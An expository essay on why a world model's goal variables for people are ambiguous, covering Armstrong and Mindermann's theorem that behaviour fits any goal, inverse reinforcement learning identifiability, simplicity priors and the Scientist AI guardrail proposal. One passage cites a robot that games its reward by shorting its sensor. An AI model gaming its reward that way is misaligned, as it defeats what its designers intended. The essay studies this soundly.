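# What goal variables in a world model mean when behaviour cannot separate goals from rationality

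## Agents inside a world model

A world model is a learned model that assigns probabilities to what happens in the world. If that world contains people, the model has to predict what they do and say. One compact way to do this is to describe them roughly as people describe each other, as agents who want things, believe things and pursue what they want more or less well. Such a model will contain goal variables, quantities that are supposed to represent what a given person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible goal as long as the person's rationality is unknown. The same ambiguity applies to a goal variable that a model has learned from behaviour.

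### How people get into a world model

The survey *World Models* (2026) links the modern idea of a world model to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns both how its surroundings respond to its actions and how to act in them. Most definitions are based on what a world model does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it as anything learned, or partly learned, that takes a history of interaction, and optionally a planned sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may change. PlaNet and Dreamer, two systems that learned from raw images, make their predictions in a compact internal state. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) concludes from them that a world model can leave out most of the world's detail, as long as it predicts the aspects that a planner or a learning algorithm can use.

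In robotics, the agent with the goal is usually outside the world model. An engineer decides that the robot should stack the cups, and the model forecasts what the cups will do. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly use "world-model" to mean the environment in which a human acts, without the human's reward. A model of human affairs has to forecast the people themselves, so their goals end up inside it.

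A world model that learns to predict text ends up modelling agents, even when nobody asks it about people. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents produce language for purposes such as persuading, entertaining or coordinating, so a body of text records what people chose to say about the world. For example, an estimate of what the seller wants helps a great deal in predicting which faults a used-car advertisement will mention and which it will leave out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about large language models. Such a model learns to continue the writing of every kind of person in its training data. It may infer that a certain kind of person would have a certain goal, and write accordingly, even if the prompt never mentions the goal. Other records, such as bank transfers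 or court filings, also reflect people's goals, because someone made the transfer or filed the suit for a reason.

This argument from economy has limits. A model with unlimited memory could store what everyone in its data had done without representing what anyone wanted, though it would have no basis for predicting what a new person would do. The argument also does not establish what form a goal variable takes. It might be an explicit sentence with a probability attached, or an unlabelled pattern spread over thousands of numbers in a neural network.

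### Coarse descriptions and simulations

A predictor could in principle simulate a person's brain step by step and read her next action off the result. A coarse agent description instead uses a few agent variables, such as what she wants, what she believes and how well she plans. Bengio and colleagues explain why limited computing power favours coarse theories. The equations of quantum physics cover every molecule, but solving them for a large system takes too much computation, so the approximations of chemistry predict better in practice, and for still larger systems the concepts of biology do. Each step up loses some accuracy and some generality. Their examples stop at biology, but the reasoning seems to extend to wants and beliefs, which let anyone predict that a commuter will run for the last train without knowing anything about her neurons. The coarse description also has a variable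 for the goal, which the simulation lacks. The simulation contains firing rates and connection strengths, and someone who wanted to know the goal would still have to work out which of these, if any, amounted to it.

### Goals, planners and what they jointly produce

A goal variable is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it and a model has to infer it from what it does observe. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rain and wet grass. Inferring rain from wet grass is harder than predicting wet grass from rain, because the inference has to weigh every other possible cause, including a sprinkler that nobody mentioned. Somebody could have checked for rain by looking out of the window, but nobody can observe a goal directly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable,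 and hold that the best anyone can generally do is infer how probable they are.

Three further terms describe what the inference is about, and one example illustrates all of them. Every evening a man sets his alarm for six the next morning, then presses snooze until seven.

His policy is the rule for what he does in every situation. It covers the mornings an observer has seen, but also mornings when the snooze button is broken or he has a flight to catch, and many others that will never happen. Any record of his behaviour therefore covers only part of his policy.

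A reward function formally represents the man's goal. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions that serve the goal better. Armstrong and Mindermann use numbers from −1 to 1. Getting up when the alarm rings might score 0.8, and dozing on might score 0.2. We use these numbers only to specify, in a form a computer can use, what would count as success for him, so we need not suppose that he has them in his head.

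The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the man's competence and all of his errors. Given the numbers above, a flawless planner would have him out of bed at six. He stays in bed, so if those numbers are right, his planner must be faulty, perhaps because it gives far too much weight to the next ten minutes of warmth. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that such human errors are systematic. People are inconsistent over time, hate losses more than they value equal gains, forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. All of this goes into the planner, including beliefs, which the coarse description of an agent lists separately.

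A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition of a policy π if together they yield that policy, so that p(R) = π. The behaviour of the man with the alarm clock has at least two decompositions. He may want to be up at six but be weak in the mornings. Or he may want to sleep until seven and set the alarm because he enjoys waking and not having to move, in which case he makes no mistake. Most people would choose the first explanation, but his behaviour is the same under both.

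More observation may help a little. If the man wants to be up at six, he might buy a clock without a snooze button when a shop offers him one. But a refusal wouldn't prove that he doesn't want to be up at six, since a planner that is faulty in the mornings could also be faulty in shops.

Both accounts give the same forecast for tomorrow morning, but anyone who wants to help the man needs to know which is right. An assistant that disabled his snooze button would help him if he is weak-willed, but would spoil his favourite hour if the other account is right. Engineers want reward functions for uses that go beyond forecasting. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward function to copying a person's policy when a system has to outperform the person, work in new surroundings or remain interpretable. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* gives a related warning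 that a robot's prediction of a plausible future is not necessarily useful for decisions. The gap can be wider with people, because even a perfect prediction of their behaviour may not settle what to do.

### The Scientist AI

The meaning of goal variables matters in practice for the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. The design combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system itself is supposed to have no goals. LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published a non-technical account by Fornasiere and colleagues in March 2026, and Bengio and colleagues followed with a formal safety argument in July.

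The July paper relies on a distinction between predicting agents and being one. An honest predictor should be able to forecast another system's planning and deception without scheming itself. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. That estimate may well depend on the agent's goals. A predictor with no stake in the outcome could therefore still mislead its users if its agent variables meant something other than what the users took them to mean. The system is unfinished, and the July paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but not a complete algorithm for doing so. Sören Mindermann, who proved the 2017 result with Armstrong, also co-wrote the 2025 proposal.

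### Two questions about a goal variable

We can ask whether a goal variable has determinate content and, if it does, whether that content is the agent's actual goal. The first question is about determinacy and the second is about accuracy, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a world model contains a variable for what the man with the alarm clock wants, and assigns a probability of 70 per cent to "to be up at six". This could be ordinary uncertainty, where there is a fact about what he wants but the model lacks the information or computing power to determine it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these two shortages in their 2025 paper, since more data reduces the first and more computation reduces the second. Indeterminacy is a different problem. If two readings of the variable go with the same predictions about everything the model could ever observe, further observation cannot favour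 either, and more computation will not help if it only makes those predictions more exact. Something other than predictive success would have to fix what the variable stands for, and if nothing does, it is hard to see what the 70 per cent is a probability of.

A variable can also have definite content but represent the wrong thing. A model trained on what people write about their mornings might end up with a variable that tracks what the man would say he wants if someone asked him, or what his wife would say about him. A researcher could test either variable in a hundred contexts and find that it behaves consistently, even though the man may flatter himself and his wife may be guessing. That consistency is evidence that the variable means something, but it does not establish that the variable represents what the man wants.

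The question about accuracy also assumes that what the agent wants is a fact independent of anyone's description of it, which is disputed. There are five views on the matter. The simplicity view is that the shortest full explanation of everything a world model could learn from, which includes far more than behaviour, will contain the agent's true goal. Interpretationism is the view that an agent's goals are whatever the best overall interpretation of its conduct ascribes to it, so there is no hidden fact for that interpretation to miss. The mechanism view is that the goal lies in the process that steers the agent from inside, in its brain or program, and that a goal variable is correct when it matches that process. The shared-language view, which is the closest to LawZero's own papers, is that words such as "wants" and "prefers" have their ordinary meaning in the model because people use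 the same words across so many different contexts. Instrumentalism is the view that the goal variable is a device for prediction, with no content beyond the forecasts it helps to produce.

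## Why every goal fits the same behaviour

Anyone who watches real people has too little data, but more data about their behaviour would not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and also her environment, meaning the possible states, the actions open to her in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. Further watching teaches this observer nothing, because the observer can already predict every action. The observer still has to choose a decomposition (p, R) of the policy π, and can use behaviour only to check that the decomposition is compatible, meaning that p(R) = π.

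### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. It returns π for R, so the pair (p, R) is compatible. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function. Observing π therefore rules out no goals, and it rules out only the planners that never produce π.

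The planner in this proof ignores its input, but the result doesn't depend on that. Another planner could find the best policy for every reward function except R, and return π for R alone. This planner responds to goals, and the pair is still compatible because the definition allows any function from reward functions to policies. People surely aren't built like that, but this objection is about which planners are plausible, and the policy contains no information about that.

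### Cake and salad

Suppose a person eats cake when she is tired and salad when she is rested. Her policy involves only two states and two actions, yet at least four interpretations of her goals and rationality fit it.

| Reading | What she wants | Reward for cake and for salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Salad | 0 and 1, tired or rested | Takes the better food when rested, the worse when tired |
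| B | Cake | 1 and 0, tired or rested | Takes the better food when tired, the worse when rested |
| C | Exactly what she does | 1 and 0 when tired, 0 and 1 when rested | Always takes the better food |
| D | Nothing | 0 and 0 | By habit: cake when tired, salad when rested |

On reading A, she gives in when she is tired. On reading B, she would love cake at every meal and denies herself whenever she has the strength. Most people would probably pick A, although B describes some dieters well. The intended decomposition is whichever pair matches considered human judgement about her. Readings C and D are degenerate decompositions because they produce the policy trivially, C by copying it into the goal and D by copying it into the planner.

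Reading B is the sign-flipped decomposition of A. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p as the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards before applying p, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) for every pair. Under A, cake scores 0 and salad 1. Reversing the signs gives 0 and −1, and adding 1 to each gives B's rewards, 1 and 0. A's planner takes the better food when she is rested and the worse when she is tired, and B's planner is its negative, which does the opposite. The added constant makes no difference, because B's planner depends only on which food scores higher.

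Learning more about her life does not help us tell A from B. Suppose that one morning, when she is rested, she asks a friend to hide the cake. Under A this is a sensible precaution, and under B it is self-denial that lasts into the evening. If she says over lunch that she wants to eat more salad, that is also an action, and under B it is another one she takes against her own wishes when rested. Each new fact adds a line to the policy, and Theorem 1 also applies to the longer policy.

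### Why the odds stay where they started

An observer might accept that no reading is certain and still expect the evidence to make one of them more probable. Bayes' rule shows why it cannot. For readings A and B,

P(A | π) / P(B | π) = [P(π | A) / P(π | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Every compatible pair yields π with certainty, so P(π | A) and P(π | B) are both 1, and so is the middle factor, their ratio. An observer who started out thinking A three times as probable as B will still think so after observing any number of meals.

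Behaviour does rule out the incompatible readings, such as that she wants salad and never errs, but this can give a false impression of progress. Suppose A starts at 30 per cent, B at 10 per cent, and incompatible readings share the other 60. Full knowledge of the policy then leaves A at 75 per cent and B at 25. Confidence in A has more than doubled, though nothing she did favoured A over B. If a world model gave a 75 per cent probability that she wants salad, that figure would reflect a three-to-one ratio that someone, or something in its training, had put in beforehand.

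The same gap appears when the observer asks only about the goal. The probability of her behaviour given a goal is a sum over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it is undefined without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. They regard this as a case of Hume's principle that an "is" cannot imply an "ought", where her behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". They also argue that a simplicity prior, the obvious candidate for P(p), fails. The result concerns only behaviour, so if A and B included different claims about her brain, a scan might favour one of them.

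### What the ambiguity can cost

Suppose an assistant cooks for her and serves k cakes and 10 − k salads over ten meals. Under A, the best menu earns 10 and the assistant's menu earns 10 − k, so its regret is k. Under B, its regret is 10 − k. The two regrets add up to 10 for every menu, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Serving only salad risks a regret of 10. Serving five of each guarantees a regret of 5, and no menu has a lower worst-case regret.

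The worst possible regret here is 10, and the assistant can guarantee no better than half of that. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version. It studies artificial agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that learns to get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. In the paper's model, a corruption function C turns the true reward in each state, a number from 0 to 1, into the reward that the agent observes.

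The proof mirrors the rewards, as in the cake and salad example. For any true reward R and corruption C, there is another possible world with true reward 1 − R and a corruption that maps x to C(1 − x). The observed rewards are identical in both worlds, so the agent behaves identically in both. Take the world with the widest gap between the best achievable total true reward, M, and the worst, m. If the agent earns a true total of G over t steps there, its regret is M − G. In the mirror world it earns t − G and the best achievable total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret any policy could have, so one of them must be at least half of that. In the ten-meal example, t and M are 10 and m is 0.

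Armstrong and Mindermann extend the regret bound to people by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best policy for her goal. If nothing limits the corruption, then whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half the maximum regret.

The bound assumes that every reward function and every corruption is possible, so it does not forecast disaster. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since on that assumption the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true one. A worst case also gives an absurd reading as much weight as a sensible one. An assistant that put 90 per cent on A and 10 per cent on B would serve salad every time and have an expected regret of only 1, but that figure depends on its prior. An assistant that used no prior could do no better than toss a coin before each meal, which holds its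 expected regret to 5 under A, B and C but ignores any information it has about her.

Everitt and colleagues get their positive results by limiting the corruption. They assume that the designers have made certain states safe and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. A similar assumption for the diner would be that she judges well when she is rested. That assumption would rule out B but not C or D, and we could not establish it by observing any number of her meals.

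### What stays open when the planner is known

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. If an observer knew that the diner never errs, they could rule out readings A and B, which both require a faulty planner. That would still leave every reward function that scores cake at least as high as salad when she is tired, and salad at least as high as cake when she is rested. These include C's rewards and D's zero rewards.

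Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that a key difficulty was degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

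P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state onwards, so the inequality means that the agent cannot gain by taking action a once and then returning to the policy. A reward of zero everywhere, which describes an agent that wants nothing, always satisfies the inequality because every action then earns the same total.

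Amin and Singh separate two kinds of leftover ambiguity. Representational ambiguity exists because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change behaviour in any environment. They also put the all-zero reward in this class. Experimental ambiguity exists because one environment may fail to separate two goals that another would separate. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which also indicates how much it values y relative to x.

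An experimenter who could set any transition probabilities would need very few experiments. The number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. Pairwise choices between states identify the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which it switches give that state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

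Every step of this procedure assumes that the agent prefers what it chooses. If someone ran it on an agent that always takes the worse option, it would return 1 − v for every true value v, with the same precision and after the same number of experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat unknown rationality as a further source of ambiguity that observing the agent in more environments may not remove.

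Noise in an agent's choices can help an observer identify its rewards, if the observer knows how the noise works. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, but they resolve the problem for agents whose objective also favours some randomness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible given each kind of data. A flawless agent's policy fits every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. A noisily rational agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, according to a fixed formula. Its policy fits a much narrower range of reward functions, because the frequency of a mistake then indicates how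 much reward it loses.

Even then, two changes to the rewards cannot be detected from behaviour. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns numbers to states. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the value of every plan from that state shifts by the same amount and the agent's choices stay the same. This is harmless if the reward is used only to compute what the agent should do.

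The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping their average, and it can make the learned reward misleading if the probabilities of those results change. Suppose the diner sometimes orders the dessert of the day, which is cake on half the days and fruit on the other half. Her orders depend on the average reward, say 0.5. That average fits a reward of 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, but it equally fits 0 and 1, or −9 and 10. All of these predict the same orders as long as the kitchen serves cake half the time. If it switches to fruit every day, the dessert is worth 0, 1 or 10, depending on which rewards were learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the results change, the learned reward can take any value. Their proof requires rewards that depend on what follows an action as well as on the action.

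These results state precisely what an observer can learn, but they all assume that the agent chooses by the rule the observer has in mind. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely fit the noise formula either. Once the rule is in doubt, the stronger ambiguity of Theorem 1 applies again.

### Beliefs that pass for goals

Since beliefs are part of the planner, false beliefs can produce the same behaviour as strange goals. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of putting pizzas in traffic would fly the same route.

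The same behaviour can still fit different goals even if the observer knows that the agent reasons perfectly. Suppose the tired diner chooses whichever food has the higher expected reward. She believes that cake gives her an 80 per cent chance of a good night's sleep and salad 30 per cent. If she values a good night at 1 and a bad one at 0, the expected reward of cake is higher by 0.5. Now suppose she wants to lie awake, perhaps to finish a novel, so that a bad night is worth 1 and a good one 0. If she also holds the opposite beliefs, with a 30 per cent chance of a good night after cake and 80 per cent after salad, the expected reward of cake is again higher by 0.5. Her choice and the margin are the same, so even the rate of her occasional slips would not show which goal she has. But an assistant that knew that cake in fact keeps people awake should bring her salad if she wants to sleep and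 cake if she wants to stay awake.

Goals and beliefs can also take the same mathematical form. Levine compares the usual account of an agent, in which a utility function represents its goals, with one from theoretical neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. For example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Beliefs are also probability distributions in this second account. If a learned world model stored its agent variables this way, their format alone would not show which were goals.

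### Recovering beliefs when the goal is given

The ambiguity shrinks considerably if the observer already knows either the agent's goal or how rationally it acts. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments and scores a point for curing the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets it to 1 with probability α. As α rises, an agent that chooses optimally switches treatments when it expects both to do equally well. Suppose the first treatment can work only when the variable is 1 and the second only when it is 0. If the agent switches at α = 0.25, it must think the first is three times as effective in its case as the second is in its own. The observer can infer this only by knowing that the agent wants a cure.

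Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *General agents contain world models*. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their proof derives the model from a policy and its goals. This model is the agent's own picture of its surroundings, given as the probability that each action leads to each result.

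Their agent accepts goals from outside and acts on them. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The authors do not assume that the agent is rational, only that it is competent: for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their algorithm sets either-or goals and notes which alternative the agent pursues, since this indicates which one it can more probably achieve. For an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another and fully visible to the agent, the estimate of a transition probability P is off by at most

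√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points, and with n = 10,000 it is below one percentage point. Richens and colleagues show that when an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy determines nothing useful about the model.

This is a strong result about agents that take instructions, but it doesn't easily apply to the diner. Nobody can give her a thousand goals and count on her to pursue each one competently. A world model's training data mostly shows people pursuing their own goals, which nobody has written down.

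The competence assumption is demanding even for artificial agents. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent with a fixed, suboptimal rule of choice will fall below any given standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. This narrows the earlier theorem by Richens and colleagues without refuting it, because that theorem sets a maximum goal length and its proof uses only a small subset of the goals. Lu and colleagues propose checking competence one transition at a time. In effect, they ask the agent to bet on whether a result will occur exactly r times or r + 1 times in n tries, and the value of r at which the agent switches its bet brackets its estimate of the result's probability. For transitions that pass, their error bound is a term proportional to 1/n plus a term for the agent's failures, whereas the earlier bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.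 The check requires the true probability, or a good measurement of it, from a source other than the agent's behaviour.

Lu and colleagues prove a result close to Theorem 1 for cases where the agent performs badly. For any set of goals at which the agent fails, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The failure may come from bad planning or from false beliefs, and they make no claim about which is the cause outside the transitions they have checked.

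In their own maze experiment, the agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the check. When the task was to write on a paper, and the pen and paper lay on transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. The experimenters could tell that its map was at fault because they had built it to compute shortest routes on an incomplete map. Someone who saw only the loops could just as well have concluded that the agent knew the maze but planned badly, or that it did not want to write.

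## What a preference for short descriptions selects

Since the cake-eater's behaviour cannot shift the odds between readings of her goal, those odds depend entirely on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann examined which explanations Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would select. They proved that three trivial explanations of her behaviour are always among the shortest, and that any explanation is about as long as one with the opposite goal. They also argued, without proving it, that the explanation most people would give is longer than the trivial ones.

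### Description length as a prior

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object x is by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. It is written K_L(x), where L is the programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because the program has to contain the record. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^−K, so every extra bit halves the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann chose this measure as the most general formal version of Occam's razor they knew of.

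The length of the shortest program that produces an object depends on the programming language. But a program in one language will run in another with an interpreter added, so changing languages adds at most the interpreter's length, which is the same for every program. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) therefore concludes that complexity is a property of the object itself. Armstrong and Mindermann are more cautious, because the interpreter can be arbitrarily long.

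No program can compute K for every object. If a 500-bit program could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That longer program would be well under a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. Writing a short program shows that an object's complexity is low, but no general method can show that it is high, since that means ruling out every shorter program. The proved parts of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument only require writing short programs, while the unproved part requires showing that no short program exists.

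### Why simplicity normally helps

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method of learning does better than any other if every possibility counts equally. Suppose an observer watches the cake-eater on thirty evenings when she is tired, and she eats cake every time. If every sequence of meals is equally probable, half of those that fit the record continue with cake and half with salad, so the observer learns nothing about evening 31 from the record.

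A simplicity prior breaks this tie. The rule "cake whenever she is tired" is shorter than "cake whenever she is tired until evening 30, and salad from then on", because the second rule needs a date and an extra clause. If these add 12 bits, the prior favours the first rule by 2^12, or 4,096 to 1. Simplicity priors are the usual response to no-free-lunch theorems, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their failure for goals as surprising.

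An observer with a misleading prior about her meals will have a chance to correct it on evening 31, when she eats something. There is no such chance with her goals, because no data can ever shift the odds between two readings that predict the same meals, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* also points out.

### Three trivial explanations

Let π be the cake-eater's policy: cake when tired, salad when rested. Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate decompositions from π alone.

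The habit pair is (p_π, 0). Its planner p_π returns π whatever reward function it receives, and its reward function is zero everywhere. This is reading D, in which she wants nothing and eats by habit.

The greedy pair is (p_g, R_π). The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action that π would take in each situation and 0 to every other action. This pair is reading C, in which she wants to do exactly what she does.

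The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), negates both parts of the greedy pair. Its planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative. We call this reading E. Under E, she wants salad when she is tired and cake when she is rested, and she picks the wrong food at every meal.

All three are compatible with her behaviour. The greedy planner picks the only action worth 1, which is the one π would take, and in the anti-greedy pair the two minus signs cancel. But none of them gives a useful account of her mistakes. Under C she never makes one, under D she loses nothing whatever she chooses, and under E she loses a point every time she eats.

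### Why they are always among the shortest

The proof converts any compatible pair (p, R), however sophisticated, into each degenerate pair in a few mechanical steps. Each conversion begins by running p on R, which yields π.

- For the habit pair, turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and attach the zero reward function.
- For the greedy pair, turn π into the reward function R_π, and attach the greedy planner.
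- For the anti-greedy pair, build the greedy pair and negate both parts.

These steps are the same for every person, so they add a roughly fixed number of bits to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann define the F-complexity of a language as the largest number of bits that any of these conversions, or the double negation by itself, can add to any pair. They call a language c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c.

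Now take the simplest compatible pair there is, and let m be its length. A program for the habit pair can consist of the program for that simplest pair plus the conversion, so its length is at most m + c. It can't be less than m, because no compatible pair is simpler than the simplest one. Therefore

m ≤ K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ m + c,

and the same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. This is Proposition 7: in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

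The proof uses no facts about people, so it applies equally to a thermostat or a chess program. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an earlier form of the argument, which shows that replacing a sensible pair with a degenerate one lengthens the description by a constant, regardless of which sensible pair is replaced. The added length is therefore no greater for a more complicated person.

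Proposition 7 does not prove that the degenerate pairs are shorter than the intended decomposition. If the intended decomposition were the shortest pair, the degenerate ones could be up to c bits longer, and the simplicity prior would favour the intended decomposition by as much as 2^c to 1. To show that the prior picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need a separate argument that the intended decomposition is substantially longer than the shortest pair.

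### The opposite goal

By Proposition 8, the lengths of (p, R) and its sign-flipped counterpart (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits in a c-reasonable language. This is because negating both parts of either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits.

For the cake-eater, flipping the signs may not make the description any longer. A program for reading A, on which she wants salad and gives in when tired, needs something like "salad 1, cake 0" and "take the maximum when rested and the minimum when tired". A programmer could turn it into a program for reading B, the sign-flipped version, by swapping the two numbers and swapping "maximum" with "minimum". The programs have the same length, so the simplicity prior gives the two readings the same probability.

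For a whole person the tie may be less exact. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable if their lengths differ by no more than c, but a small difference in bits can be a large difference in probability. If two minus signs add ten bits in total, the prior makes the version without them about a thousand times as probable. Proposition 8 allows for such a gap, and it gives no reason to expect the true goal to be in the more probable pair. A program could just as easily store "what she avoids" and negate it to get what she wants.

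### How much depends on the language

Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because the conversions are fixed computations that any such language can express. The propositions are therefore true in all of these languages, but they are informative only when c is small compared with the differences in length that we care about.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where knowing that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair tells us very little. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended decomposition and every other pair needs an extremely long program, which makes c enormous. A simplicity prior based on this language would pick out the intended decomposition, but the designer would already have to know that decomposition to build the language.

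They want to exclude such languages by requiring a reasonable one, but concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their working definition is a language whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough". This is a judgement, but I think it is a fairly safe one for ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner needs a loop over the possible actions, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action so far. Flipping a sign takes a character or two. A designer would need deliberate effort to create a language in which these operations take long descriptions but a human being takes a short one.

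### A count in invented bits

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for the cake-eater's policy over her entire life, not just her meals, takes 1,000 bits. Converting that program into any one of the degenerate pairs adds 20 bits, for a total of 1,020, while the intended decomposition takes 1,100 bits.

| Reading | Decomposition | What she wants, and how she acts | Invented length |
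|---|---|---|---|
| D | Habit planner, zero reward | Nothing; she acts by habit | 1,020 |
| C | Greedy planner, R_π | Whatever she does; she never errs | 1,020 |
| E | Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | The opposite of whatever she does; she always errs | 1,020 |
| A | Intended decomposition | Salad; she gives in when tired | 1,100 |
| B | Sign-flipped decomposition | Cake; she denies herself when rested | 1,100 |

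D, C and E are each 80 bits shorter than A, so the prior favours each of them over A by 2^80 to 1, or about 1.2 × 10^24 to 1. Her behaviour has the same probability under all five descriptions, so observing it leaves these odds unchanged. With these lengths, a simplicity prior therefore selects D, C and E, and it does not distinguish A from B.

An assistant that trusted this result would have no basis for choosing what to cook. Suppose it divides its confidence equally among D, C and E. Serving the meal she would have taken anyway scores 1 under C, −1 under E and 0 under D, so its expected reward is 0. The other meal scores 0 under all three, so every menu has the same expected reward. If the minus signs in E make its description a few bits longer, C outweighs E, and the assistant serves cake when she is tired and salad when she is rested, which only copies her choices and doesn't require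 a goal variable.

The sizes are unrealistically small, since forty characters of ordinary program text take 320 bits at eight bits each, and a person's policy would need far more than 1,000. The result depends only on how many bits the conversion adds to the policy compared with how many the intended decomposition adds. If the intended decomposition took 1,010 bits in the example, it would be favoured over the degenerate pairs by about a thousand to one.

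Readers of Armstrong's essay suggested a simple fix: discard absurd goals by example. One of them had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich with it. Any reward function on which he would rather have stabbed himself is surely wrong, and he argued that this one test removes large numbers of harmful goals. Armstrong agreed that the particular goals in his essay are easy to reject, but replied that many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that by the time there were enough examples, someone would in effect have written out the right goal by hand. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so it would take about 80 well-chosen judgements to make up the difference in the invented count.

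### Why the intended decomposition is probably longer

The whole argument depends on the assumption that the intended decomposition is much longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as Conjecture 9. They admit that the case for it is mostly qualitative, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable decomposition, so nobody can measure its length. Such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

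The conjecture is about whole people, and the toy example doesn't support it. With two states and two foods, a program for A is about as short as a program for C or D, because "salad" and "give in when tired" take no more space than the rule for her meals.

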